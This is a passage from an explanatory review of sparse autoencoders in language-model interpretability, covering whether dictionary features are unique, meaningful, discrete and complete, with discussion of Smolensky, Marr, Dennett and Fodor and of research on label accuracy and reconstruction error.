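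The spark of a dictionary is the number of columns in its smallest linearly dependent set, so the first assumption requires a spark above 2k. The three directions in the plane have a spark of 3. Codes with one active feature are therefore unique, but codes with two may not be if activities can be negative. For example, d_1 + d_2 equals −d_3, so (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, −1) give the same vector. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) describes a related result for TopK SAEs. If such an SAE has exactly k active features and no reconstruction error, its dictionary has a spark above 2k and its features are unique up to order and scale.

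Hillar and Sommer's theorem also applies to ordinary changes of coordinates, where M equals n. For k below n, the only invertible matrices that keep every k-sparse vector k-sparse are those that reorder and rescale the coordinates. If activation vectors were sparse in one set of coordinates, almost any rotation would destroy the sparsity, so those coordinates would be special even though every rotated version contained the same information.

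Nobody knows the right dictionary size M or limit k on active features, so Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, let the rival dictionary differ in both. They assume that decoding never shrinks a code with up to 2k active features below a fixed fraction of its length, and that every set of k features occurs with sufficiently varied activities. Then no rival of the same kind can reproduce every vector with a limit below k, and any smaller rival needs at least twice as many active features on some inputs. They call the features of the original dictionary atomic.

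These theorems assume that the vectors are sparse sums. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to expect that they are. It assumes that data are generated from hidden variables, such as whether an image contains an elephant. Under certain conditions, a network trained to classify the data recovers those variables up to a linear map, and sparse coding can then separate them if few are active at once. In a small illustration, the paper shows that a vision model's vector for an elephant plus its vector for a pink ball is close to its vector for a picture of both. The paper acknowledges that it is controversial to assume a fixed set of variables behind the data.

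### Whether language-model activations meet the conditions

Real activation vectors are not exact sums of a few learned features. Nelson and colleagues trained SAEs on layer 12 of Pythia-160M, a small open language model, using 4,096 features with 40 active at a time. With the activation vectors scaled to length 1, the average squared error ranged from 0.148 to 0.179 across the four designs they tried. They also proved that two SAEs with small errors must learn approximately the same dictionary and codes. This guarantee becomes exact only as the error approaches zero, and the measured errors are far from zero.

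The theorems also require features that occur together to be sufficiently distinct. Checking every set of 2k directions is infeasible for a large dictionary, so mathematicians often use a shortcut based on μ, the largest absolute dot product between any two directions. If μ(2k − 1) is below 1, every set of 2k directions is independent. But for 65,536 directions in 4,096 dimensions, μ is at least about 0.015, so the shortcut cannot guarantee uniqueness when more than 33 features are active, as they are in many SAEs.

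Nelson and colleagues instead check only combinations that the data are likely to produce. For each input, they take the 80 features that the encoder detects most strongly and measure how far their directions are from being mutually perpendicular. The measure is 0 for perpendicular directions and averages about 0.10 for random ones in 768 dimensions. For a standard TopK SAE on Pythia-160M it was 0.183, so features that occur together overlap more than random directions. A penalty on this overlap reduced the measure to 0.114 and raised the squared error from 0.166 to 0.179. This condition therefore seems easier to approach than exact reconstruction.

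Language also restricts which features can combine. A text about jazz is always a text about music, so a "jazz" feature never needs to be active without a "music" feature. Write their directions as a_m and a_j and their activities as z_m and z_j. Then, for any λ of at least 0,

z_m a_m + z_j a_j = (z_m + λ z_j) a_m + z_j (a_j − λ a_m)

Both sides give the same vector, and each feature is active on the same texts in both. However, the second direction on the right is "jazz" with some amount of "music" subtracted, and the data do not determine how much. Peng and colleagues point out this ambiguity but still regard the two descriptions as equivalent in terms of when each feature is active. The ambiguity could be widespread. In a dictionary of 131,072 features for one of Google's text-embedding models, they found 114,762 pairs in which one feature appeared to be a special case of the other.

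Training an SAE settles such ambiguities, but its loss function may determine how. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, proved that a dictionary optimal under an L1 penalty never contains a feature that turns on only while another is active. An optimal dictionary therefore cannot contain both "jazz" and "music" in their ordinary senses, whatever the network represents.

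No training set comes close to the number of samples in Hillar and Sommer's theorem. There are about 3 × 10⁹⁶ ways to choose 40 features from 4,096, and the theorem assumes 41 samples of each, while Nelson and colleagues trained on 512 million tokens. The theorem's number is sufficient, but far fewer samples may be enough. Nelson and colleagues' own theorem requires only combinations that occur in the data, although it assumes unlimited data.

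As a check, Nelson and colleagues also trained their most powerful design on artificial vectors built as exact sparse sums of random directions. The squared error fell to 0.001, and independently trained copies agreed almost perfectly on which features were active. Agreement was much lower on Pythia-160M. They suspect that the remaining obstacle for this design is that it is hard to train, so the disagreement does not prove that the activations lack a unique sparse code. For now, which of the possible codes an SAE finds depends at least partly on its design and settings.

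### Smolensky's result for linear networks

Even a unique dictionary would describe only the states of a network. A symbolic level would also need laws that say how one state leads to the next. Smolensky's chapter "Neural and Conceptual Interpretation of PDP Models", in *Parallel Distributed Processing* (PDP, 1986), examines whether such laws keep the same form when the coordinates change. It compares a description in terms of units with one in terms of patterns of activity across units, since concepts were supposed to correspond to patterns. In *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, Smolensky (1988) summarises the chapter's finding that the two descriptions obey laws of exactly the same form in a purely linear network.

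The reason takes two lines of algebra. Let u be the list of unit activities and W the matrix of connection strengths, so that the next state is

u′ = W u

Choose as many independent patterns as there are units, and make them the columns of a matrix P. Any state is then a combination of patterns, u = P v, where v lists how active each pattern is. Substituting this into the first equation and multiplying by the inverse of P gives

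v′ = (P⁻¹ W P) v

Patterns influence one another through weighted sums, just as units do. Someone who saw only the equations could not tell which set of coordinates belonged to the physical units.

A nonlinear function breaks this symmetry because it acts on each unit separately. Suppose there are two units, and the network simply applies a ReLU. Let the patterns be p_1 = (1, 1) and p_2 = (1, −1). Pattern 1 alone passes through unchanged. Pattern 2 alone has unit activities (1, −1), which become (1, 0), or half of each pattern. Together they have unit activities (2, 0), which the ReLU leaves alone, so both patterns survive in full. What happens to pattern 2 thus depends on whether pattern 1 is present. In unit coordinates the law is still simple, since each unit keeps its activity if it is positive. In pattern coordinates it is

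v_1′ = ½ [ReLU(v_1 + v_2) + ReLU(v_1 − v_2)]

v_2′ = ½ [ReLU(v_1 + v_2) − ReLU(v_1 − v_2)]

Smolensky still saw some value in the higher-level description. In most networks, each unit takes a weighted sum and then applies a nonlinear function, and most of what the network has learned is in the weights. The laws for patterns therefore approximate those for units.

### From linear networks to transformers

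A transformer combines the two cases. It reads from and writes to the residual stream linearly, so one can rotate the stream and its matrices together without changing the model's outputs. An attention head also moves information between positions linearly if its attention weights are held fixed.

The remaining steps are nonlinear. Before each layer reads the stream, most transformers rescale it by a factor that depends on the whole vector. An attention head converts its match scores into weights that sum to 1, so a stronger match at one position reduces the weight on the others. Each MLP neuron applies its nonlinear function separately, as each of Smolensky's units does.

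Feature coordinates still suit the linear half of an MLP neuron. If the neuron's input weights are w, and e is the reconstruction error, then ignoring the rescaling and any bias of the neuron's own, its input is

w · x = w · b_dec + f_1 (w · d_1) + f_2 (w · d_2) + … + w · e

Each feature adds its activity times a fixed weight to a neuron's input. If two features each add 0.6 and the neuron activates only when its input exceeds 1, neither feature activates it alone, but together they do. A law for features would have to include this interaction and similar ones for every other neuron. Transcoders are attempts to learn approximate laws of this kind.

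Overcomplete dictionaries add a difficulty that Smolensky's linear case did not have. A matrix with more columns than rows has no inverse to serve as P⁻¹, so one has to run the encoder after each step to find out which features are active. In the plane example, the vectors d_1, d_2 and d_3 have the codes (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The codes add up to (1, 1, 1), but the vectors add up to zero, whose sparsest code is (0, 0, 0). Encoding a sum of vectors in the residual stream may therefore not give the sum of their codes. It is more likely to do so when few features are active and their directions barely overlap.

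### Tests for a level of description

How much this matters depends on what counts as a level. In the 1982 book *Vision*, the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels for understanding an information-processing system: what it computes and why, which representation and algorithm it uses, and how it physically implements them. Marr noted that a representation makes some information explicit and leaves other information implicit. For example, Arabic and Roman numerals can express the same number, but multiplication is much easier with Arabic ones.

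By this test, features can form a new level even though they add no information. The objection is that a representation belongs with an algorithm that uses it. An SAE makes "Byzantine Empire" explicit for a researcher, but the transformer holds only the activation vector and never computes the SAE's code. Features belong to Marr's middle level only if the transformer's own steps depend on them. Marr's top level could be symbolic even if those steps don't depend on features. Smolensky's *Symbolic functions from neural computation* explores this possibility with networks that compute functions over symbols using only operations on numbers that individually have no conceptual meaning.

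Daniel Dennett proposed a more permissive test in the 1991 essay "Real Patterns". A pattern is real if it allows a shorter description of the data than a complete record and can be used to predict new cases. The description may contain errors, and different patterns in the same data can be equally real.

SAE features compress activations well. An activation vector of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each takes 65,536 bits. Naming 50 active features out of 65,536 takes about 590 bits, and recording how active each one is takes another 800, so the total is less than a fortieth of the original. The dictionary takes as much space as 65,536 activation vectors, but researchers can reuse it for billions of tokens. An exact record would also have to include the reconstruction error, which is another vector of 4,096 numbers.

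This advantage shrinks if the dictionary grows without limit. Suppose the directions have length 1 and the penalty is the total activity. The penalty for reproducing a vector x exactly is then at least ‖x‖, because the length of a sum is never greater than the sum of the lengths. A single direction along x achieves this minimum. Dorrell shows that, with enough directions, the dictionary with the lowest penalty has a separate entry for every direction found in the data, which makes it little more than a list of the data. Dorrell also found that real SAEs satisfy the conditions for an optimal dictionary on their training data but increasingly fail them on data further from it. The patterns SAEs find may therefore be partly specific to their training text.

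Smolensky's standard is stricter than Dennett's. Under it, one can ignore everything below a level when predicting behaviour only if the description at that level is exact. Smolensky compared symbolic accounts of intuition to classical mechanics, which approximates quantum mechanics. The planetary orbits that classical mechanics describes are surely real patterns in Dennett's sense, so a dictionary that gives an approximate description could meet Dennett's standard but not Smolensky's.

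Causal abstraction, which Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed for neural networks, uses interventions to test whether a high-level model correctly describes a network. The model has its own variables and rules, and a map assigns each state of the network to a state of the model. A researcher changes a variable in the model and makes the corresponding change in the network. If the model is a correct abstraction, the network's next state will still map to the model's next state. A model that only correlates with the network will eventually fail this test.

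An SAE supplies a map but no rules, so a dictionary alone can neither pass nor fail this test. Researchers also have to restrict their interventions to codes that the encoder could produce. In the plane example, suppose a researcher starts with the vector (1, 0), whose code is (1, 0, 0), and switches on features 2 and 3. The decoder turns the new code, (1, 1, 1), into the zero vector, and an encoder that picks the sparsest code will then return (0, 0, 0), with all three features off.

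A successful intervention can also be ambiguous, because it can show that a component matters without showing what it does. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) draw this distinction in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, and their examples include a brain region in zebra finches. Suddenly silencing this region disrupts the birds' song, but they recover after permanent damage to it, so the sudden loss must also have disturbed other regions. In transformers, later components can likewise compensate for an attention head that researchers have removed. If changing a "Byzantine Empire" feature changes the output, the feature's direction matters to the network. But a rule stated in terms of features would also have to predict which later features change and by how much.

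## Whether features mean what concepts mean

A label such as "Byzantine Empire" is a hypothesis about what a feature means, usually generated by another language model that is given texts that activate the feature and describes what they have in common. If the label is right, the feature should be active on most texts about the Byzantine Empire and on little else, and raising its activity should push the model's output towards that subject. Such a feature could plausibly refer to the Byzantine Empire, which is half of what Smolensky required of a symbol. Early evidence was encouraging, but in later tests some features missed many of the texts their labels cover, and features in networks that had learned nothing also received good labels.

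### The early evidence

Bricken and colleagues made the first detailed case in 2023, using a dictionary of 4,096 features for their one-layer transformer. To avoid relying on impressions, they picked some features whose contexts a computer can recognise without the SAE. For example, Arabic script, which has its own characters, makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which one feature was active. The neuron whose activity most closely matched that feature's responded to a mixture of non-English languages.

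The feature also affects the model's output. Its direction raises the logits of tokens used to write Arabic, and setting its activity to zero made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. Holding the feature at its highest observed value after a prompt of the numbers 1 to 10 made the model generate text that fitted the label. Because SAE training does not use the model's outputs, these effects are evidence that the transformer itself uses the direction.

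Bricken and colleagues chose these features because they were easy to test. To assess typical ones, a team member scored 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which, looking at weak as well as strong activity. By the team's own rough standard, a score above 8 meant "quite interpretable". The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant that the scorer could not even guess what the neuron represented.

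Scoring by hand is too slow for thousands of features, so the team also used Anthropic's language model Claude. Claude read examples of tokens that activated a feature and wrote an explanation. It then used only that explanation to predict the feature's activity on new text. The score was the correlation between predicted and actual activity, and features scored higher than neurons. Claude also used the explanations to judge which tokens a feature or neuron makes more likely. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

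In 2024, Anthropic researchers applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, with dictionaries of up to 34 million features. In the best-known result, they pushed the residual stream in the direction of a Golden Gate Bridge feature until Claude talked only about the bridge and identified itself as the bridge, as Grindrod (2026) recounts in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*. The direction is clearly related to the bridge, but this kind of steering is weaker evidence about what the feature contributes in ordinary use. It usually requires more activity than a feature would normally reach, and it often reduces the output to nonsense or repetition.

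### What labels leave out

A person who knows what Arabic script is can recognise it anywhere, but the Arabic feature was inactive in five random examples of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article. A different feature was active in exactly those places, and several more respond to Arabic and related scripts. The concept in the label therefore corresponds better to a group of features than to any one of them.

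Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested how common such gaps are. They collected 15 short texts that activate a feature and had a language model write ten new texts like them. For example, for a feature active on mentions of watermelon, it wrote new sentences about watermelons. The feature's sensitivity is the share of these new texts that activate it. The language model saw no label, so a badly worded label could not distort the result.

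In a dictionary of about a million features for Google's Gemma 2 2B, 1,347 of the tested features had excellent label scores (at least 0.9). Of these, 82 were active on at most half of the new texts, and 23 on at most a fifth. Human readers checked 62 new texts that did not activate their features and judged 79% of them indistinguishable from the original examples, compared with 83% for texts that did activate the feature. This suggests that the failures were mostly due to the features rather than the texts.

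Average sensitivity was high, at 0.85 to 0.87 for the million-feature dictionaries and 0.92 to 0.94 for dictionaries of about 65,000 features. The decline in larger dictionaries may be related to feature splitting. Tian and colleagues had to exclude 79% of the features in the million-feature dictionaries because they were too rare or did not respond to shortened versions of their own examples, so the averages describe the more common and simpler features that remained.

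A feature can also have a second meaning that its label omits. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, imagine a feature that is active on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, which together account for 0.01% of tokens. A random sample of test texts will probably mention neither, so the label "Socrates" gets a perfect score because the feature is off in every text, as the label implies. Zhang and Wang instead take three texts on which a feature has low, medium and high activity, and ask a language model to put them in order using only the label. Random guessing would get the order right one time in six.

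The test covered more than 28,000 features from over 600 SAEs and compared them by their average share of the SAE's total activity. Labels gave the right order 61.8% of the time for the quarter of features with the largest shares and 64.1% for the rest. The gap is small, and two of the seven SAE designs did not show it. It still complicates explaining a model with features, because the features that dominate the explanation have slightly worse labels. The overall accuracy matters more here. Labels predict a feature's activity far better than chance, but they get the order wrong in more than a third of cases.

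Dominant features also had more near-duplicates, other features with almost the same direction. In one dictionary for Pythia-160M, one feature was active on "the" and another on possessive words such as "whose". They were active 316 and 57 times in the sample but only seven times together, so labels based on the texts that activate them would differ. Yet their directions had a cosine similarity of 0.74 (1 would mean identical). When Zhang and Wang added each direction to the same prompts, the two had nearly the same effect on the output, raising the logit of the same test token by 0.56 and 0.61 on average.

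### How much comes from the text

An SAE might find interpretable features in any network that preserves the patterns in its input text. Bricken and colleagues tested this by shuffling the entries of each weight matrix in their transformer and training an SAE on the shuffled model's activations. Many of the SAE's features responded to single tokens, such as "span" or "nature". The researchers could not make much sense of the other features, and they concluded that training the transformer creates structure that is not in the text alone.

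Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) got a less reassuring result from larger models. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, they replaced the weights of Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters with random numbers, then trained SAEs on the original and randomised models. A language model labelled 100 features from each SAE. To test each label, it read texts with certain tokens marked and judged from the label whether the feature had been active on them. Labels for the randomised versions scored lower in the smallest models, much as Bricken and colleagues had found, but scores were similar in the largest.

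Scores fell to nearly chance level only in a control that gave every occurrence of a token a new random embedding, so that the same word never had the same vector twice. This suggests an explanation. Suppose the embeddings are already sparse sums, x = Dz, where the columns of D are directions and z is a sparse code. A layer that multiplies x by a random matrix W gives

W x = (W D) z

The directions are now the columns of WD, but the code z is the same. An SAE could therefore recover sparse structure from the input, even though the layer has learned nothing. Heap and colleagues found some evidence that random nonlinear layers also make their inputs sparser, but did not determine which effect matters more.

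The features themselves did differ. In randomised models they tended to respond to one or a few distinct tokens at every depth, while in trained models they responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers. Training apparently produces more abstract features, but the standard label score does not measure abstraction. Heap and colleagues stress that they are not claiming SAEs find only what a random network contains. Still, their result means a high average label score is poor evidence for concepts, because a feature labelled "the word 'span'" can score as well as one labelled with an abstract idea.

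Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the SAE instead of the transformer. In one version, each feature direction started at random and had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point. Labels for these features scored 0.88, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary SAE. The features also did as well as an ordinary SAE's in an editing test, which swaps features between "Paris" and "Tokyo" to make the model place Paris in Japan but keep French as its language.

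This restriction still left the SAEs plenty of room to learn. A direction whose cosine similarity to its starting point stays at 0.8 can reach 0.6 with any direction at right angles to that starting point. By comparison, two random directions in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304-dimensional activation space typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02. When the directions were completely fixed, the editing score dropped from 0.72–0.74 to 0.57–0.62, and the share of variance the SAE explained also fell sharply.

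When feature directions were fixed at random, the best single feature for a concept, such as a text's topic or language, still identified it with 70% accuracy, the same as in a trained SAE. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to the size of the dictionary, since among tens of thousands of features some will match almost any concept by chance. Finding a feature that fits a concept is therefore weak evidence that the transformer represents the concept as a unit.

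### Concepts, propositions and parts of meanings

Even a perfect label doesn't tell us what kind of meaning a feature has. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) distinguishes concepts, propositions and attitudes. "Golden Gate Bridge" is a concept. "The Golden Gate Bridge is large" is a proposition, which can be true or false. Believing that the bridge is large, or wanting it to be, is an attitude to that proposition. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active in a system, a list of active concepts doesn't show whether the system is representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. It also matters whether a system that represents a war is predicting the war or aiming at it, and the list doesn't show that either.

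Features need not fall under any of these headings. Grindrod credits Chalmers with observing that many features are not units of meaning in the philosopher's sense, since they track syntax, word endings or properties of the model itself. One feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, for instance, is active when the model is being sycophantic. In the dictionary of Bricken and colleagues, one feature responds to the first token of an Arabic character that the tokeniser has split in two. Smolensky's conceptual level contains the concepts people consciously use for a task, and people reading Arabic do not consciously think about half-characters. An SAE's dictionary therefore mixes candidates for that level with features that do not belong there.

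Grindrod asks whether features are the parts that make up word meanings, so that the vector for "king" would consist of features such as "masculine", "royal" and "leader". Grindrod argues that an SAE's ability to rebuild vectors by adding features does not make those features parts of a meaning. If we printed every English word on its own sheet of paper and cut each sheet into ten columns, many columns would be interchangeable. We could rebuild many words from a shared stock of columns, but we could learn nothing from them about what the words mean.

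Korznikov and colleagues similarly found that SAEs can reconstruct vectors fairly well without recovering the directions used to build them. They built artificial vectors from 3,200 known directions, some much more common than others, and trained four kinds of SAE on them. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true directions.

Features differ from strips of paper because they have recognisable labels and predictable effects, and Grindrod accepts that the labels suggest units of meaning. The actual features give this idea less support. For the word "growing" in a sentence from *Moby-Dick*, four features in the dictionary of Bricken and colleagues were noticeably active. They respond to forms of "grow", words ending in "-ing", words connected with the first person, and verbs connected with the body. The "grow" feature carries almost all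 of the word's meaning, while the others record grammar and context. Grindrod chose this example because it was unusually tidy. A random sample of Gemma features included ones for salt, sports injuries and the keyword "namespace" in computer code, none of which looks like a basic component of other meanings. Grindrod concludes that features are at the same level as words.

This conclusion does not rule out a symbolic level. A symbol for salt is still a symbol, even if it is not a component of any other meaning. Grindrod's argument counts against using dictionary features to define words, but the features could still refer to things, as words do.

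Grindrod also revives an objection that the philosopher Jerry Fodor raised against definitions, which is separate from Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn's complaint about the structure of "microfeatures". If "red" means "coloured" plus something else, we should be able to remove "coloured" and keep the rest. But whatever picks out red things already picks out coloured things, so the remainder is either the whole meaning of "red" or not a possible meaning. Fodor called this the residuum problem. It is worse for features because they come in degrees. We can halve the strength of a "royal" feature in the vector for "king", but it is unclear what the result would mean.

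The residuum problem has a close counterpart in the mathematics of sparse dictionaries. The data don't determine how much of "music" to subtract from a "jazz" feature, so the remainder depends on the SAE's training. Fodor's objection suggests that this remainder need not have a meaning of its own, though it doesn't show that either feature is useless.

### Meaning as causal role

Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, treat an SAE as a translator that turns activation vectors into short lists of symbols in an unknown, "alien" language. They compare writing a dictionary for this language to deciphering cuneiform. In their account, a feature gets its meaning from its place in a chain of causes that runs from the prompt, through other features, to the next token, and they avoid the question of what the feature resembles in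 human thought.

They applied this to the choice between verb forms such as "is" and "are" in Pythia-70M. Removing certain features from a plural subject such as "men" made the model produce singular verbs, and adding them to a singular subject had the opposite effect. They reported similar results for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. The tests also led them to correct labels that had looked right. One apparent plural feature seemed to respond specifically to plural nouns for people, such as "children". Another affected the verb only when other words came between the subject and the verb. In Pythia-70M, some of the features that marked plural nouns had no effect on the verb, so they carried information about number without contributing to agreement.

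On this approach, "plural" is a good name for a feature if plural nouns trigger it and it leads to plural verbs. Both conditions matter because features with different triggers can have almost the same effect, as Zhang and Wang's near-duplicates show. But the method is demanding. Solinsky and Pakhomov found that results from one verb pair or one sentence did not generalise, and that they could not take shortcuts. Few concepts have an effect as easy to measure as the choice between "is" and "are", and nobody could repeat this work by hand for a million features.

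### Whether a threshold makes features discrete

Unlike a word, which is either in a sentence or not, an active feature has a strength. But the SAE's encoder sets weak activity to zero, so every feature is either on or off. One could therefore try to read the active features as discrete symbols by ignoring their strengths.

A feature's label fits better when the feature is more active. When the Arabic feature is barely active, only 25% of the tokens are Arabic, but when its activity is above 5, 98% are. Counting the feature as present only above 5 would make it a more reliable symbol for Arabic, but it would miss more Arabic text. Bricken and colleagues suggest that a learned direction may lie at a slight angle to the ideal one. If so, some weak activity would be the SAE's error, and discarding it would do no harm.

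A feature's strength also affects the output. In their one-layer model, the effect on the logits is roughly proportional to the strength. If each unit of strength adds 0.5 to a token's logit, a feature at strength 1 multiplies the token's odds against an unaffected token by e^0.5, or about 1.6. At strength 6, it multiplies them by e^3, or about 20. An on-off description treats these two cases as the same. Zhang and McCoy's results for simple sentences suggest that such a description can lose a lot, since word-role pairs that were either present or absent explained much less of the language models' vectors than features with adjustable strengths did.

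Some features are active so often that knowing they are active tells us little. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) discusses features that are active on more than 10%, or even more than 50%, of all tokens, including some that track position in the text. Most of the information in such a feature is presumably in how strongly it is active.

Digital computers also run on continuous quantities. Their circuits count as discrete because a logic gate gives practically the same output for any input voltage within a certain range. The threshold in an SAE has no such effect on the transformer, which never uses it. Features would be discrete in the relevant sense if later layers responded in the same way to every strength above some level. Transformers could learn to do this. Two neurons that read a feature of strength s can jointly compute

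ReLU(s − 1) − ReLU(s − 2)

which is 0 for any strength up to 1 and 1 for any strength from 2 upwards. Whether they do so for a particular feature is an empirical question, and a researcher could answer it by varying the feature's strength and measuring the effect on later layers.

Grindrod notes that "tall" is a matter of degree, so a graded feature might suit it, whereas there is unlikely to be anything meaningful halfway between the features for salt and for air conditioning. For an all-or-nothing concept, activation strength might instead reflect how clearly the text supports the label, or how much the concept matters for the next token. Zhang and Wang's ranking test shows that activation strength is related to the label, but it does not distinguish between these possibilities.

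Grammatical number is a promising candidate for a discrete feature. Solinsky and Pakhomov found that the singular features they identified influenced the verb less than the plural ones did. They infer that the model represents the plural with a feature and the singular by the absence of that feature, an arrangement linguists call privative. A symbol that is either present or absent should behave this way. But English verbs in these sentences have only two forms, so the output would look two-valued even if the strength of the plural feature had a continuous effect inside the network.

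## Reconstruction error and the approximation thesis

Even perfectly labelled features would describe a transformer incompletely if their sum left out something the model uses, and the sum nearly always leaves something out. Hypothesis 8c in Smolensky's 1988 paper is a more exact version of his claim that conceptual accounts are only approximations. It concerns intuitive processing, meaning mental processing that does not consciously follow rules, and holds that complete, formal and precise descriptions of it are generally tractable only at the subconceptual level, the level of the units' numerical activities. An SAE's reconstruction error may measure how rough the approximation is, depending on what the error contains and where it comes from.

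### Two measures of error

The usual measure is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU):

FVU = (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − x̄‖²)

Here x̄ is the mean activation vector. An SAE that always returned x̄ would have an FVU of 1, and a perfect one would have an FVU of 0.

The other measure is behavioural. Researchers replace the activation vectors at one layer with the SAE's reconstructions, let the later layers run as usual, and record how much the model's next-token loss rises. The loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, call this rise the splice cost. Some studies instead report the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's full set of next-token probabilities shifts.

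The two measures can give completely different results. Suppose activation vectors have two entries. The first is 10 or −10 with equal probability, and later layers don't use it. The second is 1 before a plural verb and −1 before a singular one, also with equal probability, and the model multiplies it by 3 to get the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is". The total variance is 100 + 1 = 101.

One SAE reproduces the first entry exactly and always returns 0 for the second, which is the verb entry. Its FVU is 1/101, so it explains 99% of the variance. With the real activations, the model gives the correct verb a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻³), or 0.95, for a loss of 0.05. With the reconstructions, it gives each verb a probability of 0.5, and the loss rises to 0.69. A second SAE reproduces the verb entry exactly but returns 9 and −9 for the first entry. It has the same FVU, but replacing the real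 activations with its reconstructions doesn't change the loss.

Real models come surprisingly close to this example. Transformers produce a few extremely large activations, mostly at particular tokens and in particular dimensions. In the middle layers of the ten language models that Delisle and Tan studied, a single direction accounted for 70% to 99.9% of the variance. If w is that direction's share, then

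FVU = w × (FVU along the direction) + (1 − w) × (FVU everywhere else)

SAEs reproduce the dominant direction almost perfectly, and the other directions contain so little of the total variance that errors in them barely reduce the variance explained. For Qwen-2.5-7B, SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction.

A small part of a vector can also account for most of its effect on a model's output. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a 2026 survey, summarises an experiment by Wes Gurnee and colleagues, who built directions from how strongly activations affect the probability of each token in the vocabulary. For a typical concept, 16 of these directions captured only 6–7% of the variance of the vector representing it. Replacing that part with the corresponding part of another concept's vector put the other concept among the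 model's top five outputs in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for replacing the much larger remainder.

### OpenAI's scaling study

If error came only from dictionaries being too small, larger ones should eventually remove it. The best-known test is from 2024, when Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained TopK SAEs with up to 16 million features on GPT-4. They found that the error followed a regular law. For n features with k active at a time, it was

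L(n, k) = exp(α + β_k ln k + β_n ln n + γ ln k ln n) + exp(ζ + η ln k)

with α = −0.50, β_k = 0.26, β_n = −0.017, γ = −0.042, ζ = −1.32 and η = −0.085. L is the squared error divided by the error of always predicting the mean, so it is comparable to an FVU. Setting k to 64 makes the formula easier to read:

L ≈ 1.79 n^(−0.192) + 0.188

The first term shrinks as the dictionary grows, but the second, irreducible term stays constant. At 16 million features, the formula gives an error of 0.26, more than 70% of which is irreducible. Ten times as many features would reduce the error only to about 0.24. Doubling the number of active features lowers the irreducible term by about 6%, to 0.177.

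Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, fitted a similar curve to SAEs for Gemma 2 9B with about 60 active features:

FVU ≈ 2.708 n^(−0.317) + 0.186

The two floors are almost equal, but the models differ and the closeness may be a coincidence. Both floors are extrapolated from dictionaries of limited size, so neither proves that the error cannot fall further. OpenAI's formula, and therefore its floor, also applies only to short descriptions, where k is small, because reconstruction becomes trivial once about as many features are active as the vector has dimensions.

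Gao and colleagues had not expected a floor and could not say what caused it, but they suggested that it might come from unstructured noise in the activations. According to the survey, they trained SAEs on Gaussian noise of the same dimension as GPT-2's activations, and the error barely fell with width, with an exponent of about −0.04 compared with −0.26 for the real activations. A noisy component would therefore look like a floor at any feasible SAE size.

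The behavioural results depended heavily on the baseline. Putting the 16-million-feature SAE into GPT-4 preserved 98.2% of the loss difference between the intact model and one with the activations set to zero. But zeroing the residual stream ruins a model, and if it raised the loss by 10, a score of 98.2% would still leave a rise of 0.18. Gao and colleagues preferred to measure how much pretraining compute a model would need to reach the same loss. By that measure, GPT-4 with the SAE matched a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

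### What the error contains

Researchers use the term "dark matter" for the part of the activations that SAEs fail to explain. Engels and colleagues studied it in 329 public SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. They first fitted a linear map to predict the error vector from the original activation vector.

Such a map might work if, for example, an SAE has no features for the third dimension of a three-dimensional space. Its error is then always (0, 0, x_3), which is a linear function of x. Predictable error therefore suggests that the SAE has failed to learn whole regions of activation space. The linear map predicted the error with an R² of 15% to 72%, depending on the SAE. According to the survey, this figure is an average over dimensions and need not equal the share of the total error that the map explains. The squared length of the error was easier to predict, with an R² of 70% to 95%. Large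 SAEs also did badly on mostly the same tokens as small ones.

Engels and colleagues then looked at what the map could not predict, which they call the nonlinear error. In the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, with the number of active features held fixed, this error stayed roughly constant as dictionaries grew by orders of magnitude. In some other layers it fell somewhat. Larger dictionaries should have reduced the error by learning features that smaller ones missed, so the part that stayed constant probably contains few such features.

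To check this, new SAEs were trained separately on each part. The one trained on the nonlinear error left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the one trained on the linear error, and its features were about five points less interpretable. These differences are in the expected direction but modest. Both parts were hard to describe sparsely, so the linear error is hardly a clean set of missing concepts either.

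The nonlinear error that persists as dictionaries grow still affects later layers. Adding either part of the error back to the reconstruction reduced the loss roughly in proportion to that part's size.

### Whether SAE errors are worse than random ones

In GPT-2, SAE errors initially seemed unusually harmful. Gurnee (2024), in *SAE Reconstruction Errors Are (Empirically) Pathological*, replaced residual stream vectors either with their reconstructions or with random points at the same distance from the original. Depending on the layer, the reconstructions caused 2.2 to 4.5 times as much KL divergence as the random points. SAEs tend to return slightly shortened vectors, but this did not explain the difference, since shortening the original vectors by the same amount had almost no effect.

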